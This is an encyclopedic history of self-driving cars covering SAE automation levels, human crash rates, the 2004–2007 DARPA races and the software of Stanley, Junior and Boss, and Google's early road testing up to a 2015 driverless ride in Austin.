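# Self-driving cars from the DARPA races to robotaxis, 2004–2026

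## What counts as driverless, and how safely people drive

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of the work of a human driver. Universities and carmakers were building experimental ones by the 1980s, but the modern effort grew out of races that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held between 2004 and 2007. Robot cars finished a desert course in 2005 and a mock city course in 2007. Taxi services with nobody at the wheel reached large scale only between 2024 and 2026.

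Nearly twenty years passed between convincing demonstrations of self-driving cars and large driverless services. Comparing the possible explanations requires knowing what the cars were doing at each date. Everyday language doesn't make this clear, because people have said "the car drove itself" about both a robot on a closed desert course and a taxi with an empty front seat in city traffic.

### The driving task

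A self-driving system repeats the same loop many times a second because the scene keeps changing. It senses what is around the car, predicts what other road users will do, chooses a path, and controls the steering, brakes and motor to follow it.

A self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way street, with a parked van ahead of them both. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) detect the cyclist, the van and an oncoming car. The cyclist will probably swing out to get around the van, and the software has to predict this. The car can hang back or pass early. If it hangs back, the control step turns that choice into a particular pressure on the brakes. If the cyclist pulls over a second later, hanging back is no longer the right plan.

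A mistake in one step affects the steps after it. If the sensing step misses a cyclist, no later step can allow for her. Other people also respond to the car. When it edges out at a junction, some drivers yield and others speed up, so the software can't simply forecast the traffic and then choose its own path.

The industry takes its vocabulary from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, a society of automotive and aerospace engineers. Under J3016, the driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers, and signaling with lights or horn. It doesn't include deciding where and when to travel, so a passenger who types in an address isn't driving.

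Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, discussed the difficulty of automating driving in SAE International's 2021 interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*. She said that engineers could already automate steering and speed, and that the tough part was fully detecting and responding to objects and events.

### Levels, domains and the people in the background

The standard sorts driving systems into six levels according to who does which part of the task.

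| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Coping when the system fails or reaches its limits | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Human and system share | Human | Human | Within limits |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Within limits |
| 3 | System | System | Human, after an alert | Within limits |
| 4 | System | System | System | Within limits |
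| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human could drive |

Levels 2 and 4 matter most for this history. At Level 2 the system steers and sets the speed while a human supervises constantly. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise were both Level 2 when Wendling discussed them in 2021. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but a camera monitors the driver's face and the system switches itself off if the driver stops paying attention. The driver must respond to hazards, such as something falling off the truck ahead, whether or not the system gives a warning. Tesla at that time relied mainly on a sensor in the steering wheel to check that the driver was attentive. Some owners fooled it by hanging a weight on the wheel, and a few left the driver's seat, though the standard still counted all of them as driving.

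At Level 4 the system does all the driving within stated limits, and it also has to get itself out of trouble. SAE International gives the case of a car that works only in a mapped-off city center and develops a fault: it turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Nobody inside has to do anything. At Level 3, by contrast, the system may ask a person to take over, and gives that person at least several seconds to do so. The best-known Level 4 vehicles are the robotaxis of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's car project. (A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire and that its makers intend to run without a driver.)

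Wendling told SAE International that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus", a term marketing departments use. That seems right, since the person in the driver's seat either has to keep watching or doesn't.

The stated limits make up the operating domain, meaning the roads, area, speeds and weather in which a system is designed to drive. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The difficulty of building a system can depend more on its domain than on its level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 system that handles open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may also draw the limits to suit its revenue prospects or its appetite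 for risk, so a small domain does not always reflect weak technology.

Before developers run such a system without a human driver, they test it with a safety driver, a trained person who watches the road and takes over when necessary. If a safety driver in a future robotaxi brakes whenever the software misreads a construction zone, that person is keeping the car safe, much as a driver does at Level 2. The standard still classes the car as Level 4, because a level records what the designers intend the finished system to do. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify it.

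*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, treats a level and its operating domain together as a promise by the developer to the public. This seems right, since a company that announces a Level 4 car is stating an aim. The evidence that it has met that aim has to come from how the car performs without a safety driver.

Even then, people may be involved from a distance. Suppose a double-parked delivery truck blocks the lane, and the only way past is across a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The robotaxi stops and signals a person in the operations center. If that person steers it past the truck with a joystick and a video link, this is remote driving, and Wendling would class the car as Level 3. If the person tells the car to go around and it carries out the maneuver itself, this is remote assistance, and the car is Level 4. The help can be as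 slight as confirming through the car's cameras that an object in the road is an empty bag. An industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, makes the same distinction, defining remote assistance as guidance or suggestions without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC, 2023).

Here, "driverless" means only that a car operates on public roads with no human driver or safety monitor inside it. The term applies regardless of how much help the car gets from outside, which a bystander cannot tell from the empty seat.

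### Four meanings of "the car drove itself"

"Driverless" can mean that the car completed a rehearsed route. The developer picks the road, maps it, drives it until the software can handle it, and waits for a dry day. Such a run is an achievement, since the whole system has to work, but it doesn't show how the car would do on nearby streets it hasn't rehearsed.

"Driverless" can mean a supervised drive on ordinary roads in real traffic, with a person ready to take over. Examples include a Level 2 car on its owner's commute and a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver. The machine and the person cover these miles together, so a clean record may be due in good part to the person.

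On a driverless ride in a limited area, nobody in the car can catch the software's mistakes. The software has to handle whatever turns up inside its operating domain, including its own breakdowns, or stop safely. Remote staff can help when a lane is blocked, but there is no time to consult them when a child runs into the street.

Under SAE International's definition, a Level 5 system can handle any road, at any hour and in any weather, that a typically skilled human could reasonably handle. It doesn't have to handle white-out snowstorms or flooded roads, since those stop people too. Many people picture Level 5 when they hear "self-driving car", but a taxi service that covers one city is still a long way from it, however well it works. Only a Level 5 car would take someone who can't drive everywhere that a car with a driver goes.

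SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because some people use it to mean that no driver is present, and others to mean that a system does any part of the driving. The important distinction is between demonstration and deployment. In a demonstration, the developer chooses the road and the time, and can stop when the run is over. In a deployment, passengers choose the trips, the service runs day after day, and the developer can't choose when rare events happen. How rare those events are depends on how well people drive, because a driverless fleet has to match human drivers.

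### How safely people drive

People drive fairly safely, measured by deaths per mile. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts everyone who dies within 30 days of a crash on a public road, including pedestrians and cyclists. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the annual US rate from 2014 to 2025 ranged from 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, and was an estimated 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, though it is usually lower in the first half of a year than over the full year.

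Less serious crashes are far more common. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists about 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.294 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 per million miles.

Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and an operator counts every crash involving any of its cars, so a fleet's crash count is better compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes than with the number of crashes. Using federal data, the National Safety Council (NSC), a nonprofit, counts 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2024, or 3.3 per million miles. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police. Including those, the NSC estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes that year, more than twice the number of police-reported crashes.

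The national average includes drunk drivers. NHTSA reports that crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30 percent of traffic deaths in 2024. A careful, sober driver is presumably safer than average, so a robotaxi could beat the average and still be less safe than that driver. Death rates also vary by state, from an estimated 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island in 2025 to 1.59 in New Mexico. This is one reason a fair test of a robotaxi fleet needs figures for the cities where it operates.

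The national figures are good enough, however, for judging a demonstration. In 2024 Americans drove 3,294 billion miles and 39,254 people died in crashes, which is one death for every 84 million miles. A car that completed a 60-mile run without a mistake, roughly the distance of the 2007 mock-city race, would have to repeat it 1.4 million times to cover 84 million miles. At one run a day, that would take more than 3,800 years. Using another year's death rate changes the result little, to about 1.2 million repeats for 2021 or 1.5 million for 2014.

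The same division works for milder outcomes, again with the 2024 figures from NHTSA:

| Outcome | Number in 2024 | Miles driven per occurrence | 60-mile runs to cover that distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported crash | 6,180,241 | 533,000 | 8,900 |
| Crash with a non-fatal injury | 1,676,700 | 2.0 million | 33,000 |
| Fatal crash | 36,297 | 91 million | 1.5 million |
| Death | 39,254 | 84 million | 1.4 million |

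The last two rows differ because some crashes kill more than one person. For statistical reasons, driving one of these distances without an incident would not prove that a car is as safe as a human driver, but the distances indicate the scale of the problem.

A perfect demonstration is weak evidence that a robot car is safe. Based on the per-vehicle figure, an average human driver completes a 60-mile trip without a police-reported crash about 4,999 times out of 5,000. A robot car that crashed fifty times as often would still complete the trip without a crash about 99 times out of 100.

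## The DARPA races of 2004 to 2007

Two long highway drives in 1995 showed how much of the driving a computer could do under human supervision. Ernst Dickmanns's group at the German armed forces university in Munich sent a Mercedes sedan on a trip of about 1,000 miles to Denmark, and the car drove itself for roughly 95 percent of the way. Two Carnegie Mellon University researchers crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did 98 percent of the steering over about 2,850 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) called such results impressive but said that driving in traffic still needed research to become reliable enough.

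Congress had called for a third of US military ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports a consensus that existing research programs could not deliver the technology in time. DARPA therefore offered prize money to whoever could build a driverless vehicle that finished a course.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
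| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 55 miles, mostly streets on a former air base |
| Teams registered | 107 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | Sandstorm, 7.4 miles | Stanley, 6 h 54 min | Boss, 4 h 10 min |
| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

### Two races across the desert

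In the 2004 race the robots had ten hours to get from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) reported that the rules banned remote control and rebooting along the way. Two of the 15 finalists withdrew, according to a vehicle-by-vehicle list on the website Overbot, and the other 13 set off.

Eight of the 15 entries traveled less than a mile, the Associated Press reported in The Washington Times (2004). Brakes stuck, axles broke and vehicles rolled over. One robot hit a concrete obstacle at the start. Another left the route after three-quarters of a mile and sat there for 90 minutes while its sensors failed to find the way back. Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon's converted Hummer, went farthest before it misjudged a switchback, by six inches according to the university's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. The Hummer got stuck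 on a bank of earth and caught fire. The third-best robot, a Toyota pickup, stopped to let a tow truck pass and then got stuck on a football-sized rock, according to Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004).

DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the whole course. The Stanford University team took this to mean that the problem was mainly software, and for 2005 it started with a nearly standard Volkswagen Touareg, which it named Stanley.

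The second race left out some of the difficulties of ordinary driving. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 points that marked out a corridor between 3 and 30 meters wide, with speed limits from 5 to 50 mph, so the robots did not have to choose a route. No one could drive the course beforehand, but it had no moving obstacles, as Urmson, Baker and colleagues note in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009). When one robot caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so that the faster one could pass it as a stationary obstacle. The robots still had to find the road, and spot and avoid obstacles at speed, for seven hours without human help.

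Five robots finished the 2005 course. Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours 53 minutes 58 seconds. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm took 11 minutes longer, and the university's other robot, H1ghlander, took 7 hours 14 minutes, according to socalTECH's *Robotic Vehicles Complete Challenge, Stanford Wins $2M* (2005). Only four robots finished within the ten-hour limit, as Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, noted in *Toward Robotic Cars* (2010).

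### How Stanley drove

Stanley is a clear example of a modular system, in which engineers split the driving software into stages and define the interfaces between them. About 30 programs ran at the same time on three computers in the trunk. Data flowed one way, from the sensors through perception and planning to the steering, throttle and brakes. Stanley had no stage for predicting other traffic, because nothing else on the course was supposed to move.

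The software first estimated the car's position, velocity and orientation. A statistical filter did this a hundred times a second by combining satellite positioning (GPS), a GPS compass, motion sensors and wheel speeds. If GPS dropped out, the filter used the gyroscopes and wheel speeds and assumed that the car could move only in the direction it was pointing. On a paved test road, the estimated position was 1.7 meters off after 1.3 kilometers without GPS. In the race, the software would also slow the car to 10 mph during an outage.

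Five lasers on the roof, each tilted at a slightly different angle, swept lines across the ground up to about 25 meters ahead. As the car moved, these lines built up a three-dimensional cloud of points. The software sorted the points into a grid and marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimeters. It marked cells with readings but no such pair as drivable, and cells with no readings as unknown.

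This simple rule often mistook drivable ground for obstacles. If the estimate of the car's pitch drifts by half a degree between two scans, flat ground 25 meters away seems to jump by about 22 centimeters, more than the threshold. On test data, the rule labeled 12.6 percent of known drivable ground as obstacle, and such false obstacles could force the car off the road.

Thrun and colleagues noticed that the error grew with the time between the two measurements. They therefore replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic one. For two points with heights Z₁ and Z₂, the software declared an obstacle only if

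P(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α

where δ is the height threshold and α is a level of confidence such as 0.05. The assumed measurement error grew with the time between the readings, so two points from the same moment could reveal a small rock, while two points taken further apart in time had to differ by more.

The team used human driving to tune δ, α and the error terms automatically. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labeled the cells under its path as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacle. (Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from human driving, had used a similar idea years before.) A tuning program then changed one parameter at a time, kept any change that improved the labeling, and tried smaller steps when no change did.

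On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacle fell from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent. The share of the side strips marked as obstacle barely changed, from 22.6 to 22.0 percent, which shows that the program had not cut false alarms simply by ceasing to report obstacles. That share was far below 100 percent because most of the ground beside the road was also flat.

The lasers could reliably find obstacles only about 22 meters ahead, which was enough for 25 mph. The team thought it would need 35 mph. A color camera could see much farther, but the color of a drivable road changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens. Stanley's software dealt with this by using the lasers to teach the camera:

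1. The lasers found a patch of drivable ground, typically 10 to 20 meters ahead.
2. The software located that patch in the camera image and summarized its pixels as a few clusters of similar colors.
3. It compared these with clusters it had stored earlier. A close match adjusted the stored cluster slightly, and a new color started a new cluster.
4. It then marked as drivable every part of the image that resembled a stored cluster and connected to the original patch.

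When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass during qualifying, the camera system adapted in less than a second. Its range was often 70 meters. The system could be wrong, because harmless ground can change color, so the team let it control only speed. If the camera showed no clear corridor within 40 meters, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and steered by the laser map. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes. Sandstorm took 7 hours 4 minutes 50 seconds, so the camera may well have decided the race.

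Before the start, the software took about 20 seconds to smooth DARPA's corridor into a curve the car could follow. Ten times a second during the race, it compared possible shifts to the left or right of that curve, made at different rates, such as a quick swerve around a rock or a gentle nudge for a gradual bend. The planner discarded any maneuver the car could not perform and scored the rest by whether they hit obstacles, left the corridor or strayed from the middle of the road. The preference for the middle took little computation and was useful because most desert obstacles are at the edges. The planner treated unknown ground as drivable so that Stanley wouldn't swerve around puddles.

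The car drove at the lowest of three recommended speeds, which came from the planner, a fault monitor, and a component that considered slope and roughness. The third could not detect a rut before the car hit it. It lowered its recommendation after a jolt and then raised it slowly with distance, which helped because ruts tend to come in groups. The team used a recording of a human driver to set the acceptable level of shock and the rate at which speed recovered.

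Finally, a controller turned the chosen path into movements of the steering wheel. Its basic rule was

steering angle = ψ + arctan(kx / u)

where ψ is the angle between the car and the path, x is the distance of the front wheels from the path, u is the speed and k sets how strongly the controller corrects. With k at 1, being a meter off the path adds about 11 degrees of steering at 11 mph, but only 4 degrees at 34 mph.

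Stanley did more than follow GPS points in the race. In Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest section, it drove an average of 66 centimeters right of the center of DARPA's corridor because a bank of earth extended into the corridor from the left. Thrun and colleagues suspect driving down the center would have been fatal in many places.

During the desert race, Stanley's stream of laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds. The resulting wrong time stamps put phantom obstacles into its map, which made Stanley swerve significantly four times, once onto a bank beside the road and once on an open lake bed. Stanley lost time, but on a street with oncoming traffic, such a swerve could have caused a crash.

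### The mock city

The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, was held on the streets of the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. Robots had to obey California traffic rules, take their turn at four-way stops, merge, pass stopped vehicles, park, and make a U-turn if a road was blocked. DARPA narrowed the field using technical papers, site visits and a qualifying round. One qualifying test required robots to judge gaps in dense traffic. Other tests included parked cars, construction areas and an unexpectedly blocked road.

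Eleven robots shared the final course with DARPA's drivers in about 50 cars. Six robots finished, three of them without human intervention. Stanford's new car, Junior, crossed the line a minute before Carnegie Mellon's Boss, according to Xconomy's *Despite Strong Showing, MIT Team Finishes Out of the Money*. But Boss won because it was about 19 minutes faster after adjustments for pauses. Virginia Tech's Odin came third.

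Stanley's sensors all faced forward, which made them unsuitable for junctions. Junior had a 64-beam laser scanner on its roof that spun up to 15 times a second and covered the full circle around the car. Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues explain in *Junior* how it could detect something as low as a curb. On flat ground, each beam traces a ring around the car. A slope or a curb pushes neighboring rings closer together, and at a wall they nearly meet. The software looked for rings that were closer together than expected, which detected small obstacles better than comparing heights did. It ignored anything that hung higher than the roof, such as a branch.

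The software needed a new stage to track other vehicles. It reduced the laser data to a flat outline of the nearest obstacle in each direction, then compared outlines from two moments. Something solid in a space that had just been empty was evidence of movement. The software then tried many rectangles of different sizes, positions and speeds to represent the object, and kept those that best matched the following scans. It could usually track a moving object reliably within three sightings.

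The car also had to determine which lane it was in. DARPA supplied a digital map of the roads, but both the map and GPS contained errors. Lasers pointed at the ground detected lane markings, because paint reflects infrared light differently from asphalt. The software compared the markings and curbs with the map to correct its estimate of the car's sideways position. Corrections of a meter or more were common in the final. In one test the error was 80 centimeters, enough to put Junior's wheels on the center line.

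Junior, unlike Stanley, had to choose its own streets. Its planner worked out the expected time to the next checkpoint from every place on the map, so that if the car left the best route it would already know how to continue. The calculation was

V(x) = min over u of [ c(x, u) + Σ p(y | x, u) V(y) ]

Here V(x) is the expected cost of getting to the checkpoint from x, c is the cost of taking action u, and p is the probability that the action leads to y. The sum runs over all the places y where the car might end up. If a lane change has only a 10 percent chance of succeeding at any one spot, leaving it to the last moment has a high expected cost, so Junior tended to change lanes early. The planner also added a penalty for risky maneuvers such as left turns across traffic.

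Junior's software followed traffic rules using a finite state machine with 13 driving modes and conditions for switching between them. There were modes for waiting at stop signs, crossing junctions, making U-turns and driving in parking lots. At a junction, the software checked marked zones where other cars might have priority, and held Junior back until they were clear. If the car waited too long behind an obstruction, a timer relaxed some of the rules. Junior could then cross the yellow line when the way was clear, next try a U-turn, and finally drive to a nearby map point by any drivable path, regardless of traffic law.

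In parking lots and on blocked roads, Junior needed a planner that did not depend on lanes. The standard A* method searches a grid for the shortest route, but its routes have corners too sharp for a car. Junior's version, hybrid A*, stored for each grid square it reached the exact position and heading that a particular steering command would give the car. The car could therefore drive any path the search found, although the search could miss a path that existed. A search took up to a tenth of a second.

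Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, had the same kind of rooftop laser and split its planning similarly. One layer chose streets, a second decided when to change lanes or cross a junction, and a third picked the exact path. Its team put unusual effort into helping the car recover when it got stuck. If Boss couldn't get down a lane, it tried to reach a series of points ahead, backed up for a different view and tried again, and then considered a U-turn. If it had moved less than a meter in five minutes, it picked a nearby point partly at random and drove there. Urmson and colleagues call this robustness a key element of their win.

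### What went wrong in 2007

Boss needed its recovery routines. In qualifying, its wheels threw up a cloud of dust that the software took for an obstacle, and the car sat turning its wheels back and forth for about a minute. In the final, Boss misjudged the direction of a partly hidden vehicle, swerved toward a concrete wall and stopped so close that its planner found no way out. It resumed after about a minute, when its estimate of its own position happened to shift by 2 centimeters. Later, a bug kept the car ahead in the planner's list of obstacles after it had moved off, so Boss made a U-turn and drove 1.7 extra miles.

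Junior had been too cautious in qualifying, so the team reduced the gap it needed for merging. In its worst moment, during the final, it turned so closely in front of a robot traveling at 20 mph that the drivers supervising the other robot paused it. DARPA ruled that Junior had broken no rule. The reduced gap had corrected Junior's excessive caution at low speeds but was too small for traffic moving faster.

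The failure the teams examined most closely was a collision between Cornell University's Skynet and Talos, the entry from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Members of both teams compared logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the collision from each side.

Skynet had trouble turning into a traffic circle. Its software had drawn the lane by joining DARPA's map points with straight lines, which cut off part of the sharp turn, and concrete barriers took up much of the rest. Small fluctuations in the sensor data repeatedly made the path seem blocked, so the car kept braking. Then a phantom obstacle appeared for about two seconds, and Skynet's recovery routine reversed the car one car length, almost back to the stop line, before it tried again.

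Talos was coming up behind Skynet. It should have waited behind the DARPA car that was following Skynet, but a bug had made the lane on its map 3 meters too wide, so it drove around that car and then began to pass Skynet. Its software sorted objects into static and moving without trying to recognize vehicles, and it counted an object as moving only above about 7 mph. Skynet was moving forward at half that speed, so Talos classified it as a cluster of static objects, did not predict where it would go, and turned back in across its path.

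Skynet's planner was ignoring Talos, too, because Talos was outside the lane Skynet had drawn. Skynet's sensors began tracking Talos as a moving object only a second before the collision. Talos was traveling at about 3 mph. Neither car suffered more than scrapes, and both finished the race.

Only the extra-wide lane was a simple bug. The speed threshold was there for a good reason: as Talos moved, its lasers saw walls from changing angles, which could make the walls seem to move too. A lower threshold would have detected Skynet, but also many imaginary cars. Cornell's method of matching sensor readings to objects made the opposite error and produced the phantom. A person would have known that a car that was in the middle of a junction and had just reversed might well move again.

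The same weakness had already contributed to another collision that day. Talos had met Caroline, a German team's car, in an open area. Talos's software treated Caroline as a static object and tried to steer around it, but Caroline was slowly driving toward Talos. The MIT and German teams agreed that Caroline was at fault, according to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007), but MIT's software also appears, from Talos's logs, to have contributed. Urmson and colleagues count only one collision in the race, but Fletcher and colleagues document both, along with five close calls.

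### What the races left out

Nobody sat in the robots, but the course was closed to the public, and a DARPA driver followed each robot and could stop it by radio. Officials also cleared traffic jams by pausing cars. Junior was paused for 1 hour 18 minutes of its 5 hours 23 minutes. Montemerlo and colleagues admit it's unclear whether Junior, or any other robot in the race, would have acted sensibly in lasting congestion.

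The course had no pedestrians or cyclists, and the Stanford team had never tested Junior with either. Junior also could not handle traffic lights. The speed limit was generally 30 mph. Stanley had reached 38 mph two years earlier, but in open desert with nothing moving around it. Urmson and colleagues note that the race also lacked the dense traffic and varied weather of real cities.

Maps also helped the cars a great deal. DARPA handed out the road map a day before the race and also supplied an aerial photograph. Stanford's team spent three hours correcting the map by hand and added about 400 points to the 629 that marked the lanes. In *Toward Robotic Cars*, Thrun wrote that none of the races dealt with changes such as new roads, moved lanes and construction zones. This is a slight overstatement, because qualifying included a blocked road and construction areas. But a team preparing one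 small site for one day was unlikely to have trouble with an outdated map, whereas a taxi service would face that problem all the time.

The biggest limitation of the races was how few miles the cars had driven. Stanley had driven a little over 1,200 miles by itself before its race. It needed a human to step in about once a mile at the end of 2004 and once every 20 miles by July 2005, and it drove the last 418 miles before qualifying without a failure. That is fast progress, but Americans drive about 533,000 miles for every police-reported crash. Boss had covered about 1,900 miles in testing. In the 2007 final, the eleven robots together drove less than 700 miles and had two collisions. Both were minor and between robots, so they don't give a crash rate for ordinary streets, but they do show that the cars were nowhere near the human standard. Thrun himself called the systems "still far too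 unreliable for practical use" and said their sensors, computers and software would have to become orders of magnitude more reliable.

Carnegie Mellon's team was just as frank about what it had not solved. No sensor on the market had the range and coverage for city driving, and the 64-beam laser was too coarse at long distances. Boss identified vehicles crudely, as anything in a lane or parking lot that had recently moved, and would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. The team also did not know how to prove that such a system was safe. It had tested Boss on a playbook of more than 250 situations, from ordinary stop signs to jammed junctions, and thought this had worked fairly well for a race. But Urmson and colleagues warned that developers could too easily "teach to the test" and build a car that passed every scenario but failed in more varied conditions.

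They were also unsure how much a robot would need to understand about people. Human drivers negotiate with eye contact, gestures and small changes in speed. DARPA's traffic drivers couldn't make eye contact with the robots, so they had begun watching the robots' front wheels to predict what they would do next. Urmson and colleagues thought that people might adapt to robots more easily than the reverse.

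They also suggested letting the car ask a human for help. They counted three occasions in the final when Boss might have done so, and estimated that this would have saved about 15 minutes. It would also have let them remove much of the complicated software for getting unstuck. But they wrote that it would be difficult to make the car capable enough that it didn't ask too often. Urmson and Thrun soon faced that problem on public roads at Google.

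## Google's road tests and the forecasts that failed

Google began its self-driving car project in early 2009 under Thrun, and Urmson joined from Carnegie Mellon. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the engineers to make a car drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. The team completed the first route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). According to X, the Google laboratory that ran the project, the other early goal was to drive 100,000 miles on public roads. Modified Toyota Priuses drove over the Golden Gate Bridge and down the curves of Lombard Street in San Francisco.

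The ten routes were harder than a DARPA race in that the traffic was real, but the engineers knew the roads in advance and could practice on them, and a person sat at the wheel. By October 2010 the cars had covered 140,000 miles with one accident, in which another car hit a Google car stopped at a traffic light, according to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). That was a good record for a new machine under supervision, but an average driver would more likely than not cover the same distance without a police-reported crash.

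### Driving on a map

Google's cars depended on maps far more detailed than the one DARPA supplied in 2007. Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) describes the method. Before a car drove itself in a new part of town, Google's staff took the sensors through the streets, and the lidar built a three-dimensional picture. A mapping team then labeled fixed features, such as driveways, fire hydrants and intersections. The finished map included the height of the curbs and the exact position of each traffic light.

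When a car later drove there by itself, its software compared the live sensor readings with the stored picture and found the position where the two matched. This located the car to within 10 centimeters without relying on GPS. Junior had corrected its position in a similar way, but only from lane markings and curbs.

The map also left less for the software to work out while driving. If the map records where a traffic light hangs, the software needs to check only a small part of the camera image to see whether the light is red. Anything the sensors detect that isn't on the map is probably a pedestrian, a vehicle or something new, such as a construction zone. But no map shows whether a cyclist is about to swing out. Urmson wrote in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a paper for a 2014 symposium, that the software also used machine learning and hundreds of thousands of miles of driving data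 to predict what other road users would do. The New York Times' *Google's Road Map to Global Domination* (2013) therefore overstated the role of maps when it credited them, rather than any breakthrough in artificial intelligence, with the cars' success.

The drawback was that streets change. Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* reported that John Leonard, a roboticist at MIT, was working on software that would let a car map the world as it drove, which he thought would cope better with changes. Google instead had its cars detect changes such as orange cones and report them to the mapping team, which updated the map for the whole fleet. This worked, but Google had to survey each new area before its cars could drive there.

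### Why Google gave up on a highway product

Google at first considered selling a system that would drive on highways while the owner supervised. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, said the company had seen this as a quick way to get to market, according to AM Online's *Google admits drivers fell asleep in tests of self-driving cars* (2017).

In fall 2012 the software was good enough for people outside the team to try. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), Google employees volunteered to commute in the company's Lexus test cars. They drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention and knew a camera was filming them.

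The volunteers liked the system. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the volunteers didn't keep watching the road. One turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Videos also showed people napping and putting on makeup, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017).

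Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but in studies drivers were slow to take back control. Drivers in a Virginia Tech study needed five to eight seconds to do so safely, during which a car at 65 mph travels roughly 480 to 760 feet. Some people in an NHTSA study took up to 17 seconds, enough time to travel about three-tenths of a mile at that speed. A driver who has just looked up may also not understand the situation well enough to make the right decision.

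Google didn't publish how many volunteers there were or how often they looked away, and it was defending a decision it had already made. Still, the volunteers worked for Google and knew about the camera, so ordinary buyers would presumably have been less careful. Better software doesn't remove the problem, because people trust a system sooner when it rarely fails and may then be less ready for the failures that remain.

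Google therefore decided to build cars that would drive from door to door without human help, which would also serve people who can't drive. It gave up an early product, a supervised highway car, to pursue a much harder technical goal. With no driver to take over in a confusing construction zone, a car has to get through the zone or stop safely. Google had also moved most of its testing from freeways to city streets. Its post *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* explained that a mile of city driving is much more complex than a mile of freeway driving. Its examples were jaywalkers, cars lurching out of hidden driveways, and double-parked trucks that block both the lane and the view.

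### One ride in Austin

On October 20, 2015, Steve Mahan, a legally blind former director of a California center for the blind, rode alone through residential streets in Austin, Texas. The car was Firefly, a small Google prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. He went from a park to a doctor's office, according to Waymo (2017). Waymo (2023) calls him the first person to ride in a fully autonomous vehicle with no human driver.

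Google had worked up to the Austin ride slowly. Mahan sat in the driver's seat of a Prius in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort, and rode in a closed parking lot in 2014. Bailiwick Express (2016) reported that Google then spent six months analyzing its technology before it allowed the ride. In Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016), the engineer who invited Mahan recalls that the car handled four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian with a stroller, and turned left across traffic without a green arrow.

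This ride was impressive and driverless in the strict sense, but it was a demonstration, and one safe trip is weak evidence of safety.

The engineer wrote that he had been confident the car could handle even the most challenging situations. But Google kept test drivers at the wheel for its next million miles, and it disclosed the ride only in December 2016, when it turned the project into a company called Waymo. Another engineer, Nathaniel Fairfield, was more guarded. "We've had almost driverless technology for a decade," he said, according to eeDesignIt's *Google’s driverless car transports blind man*, and added that the hard parts of driving were what took the time.

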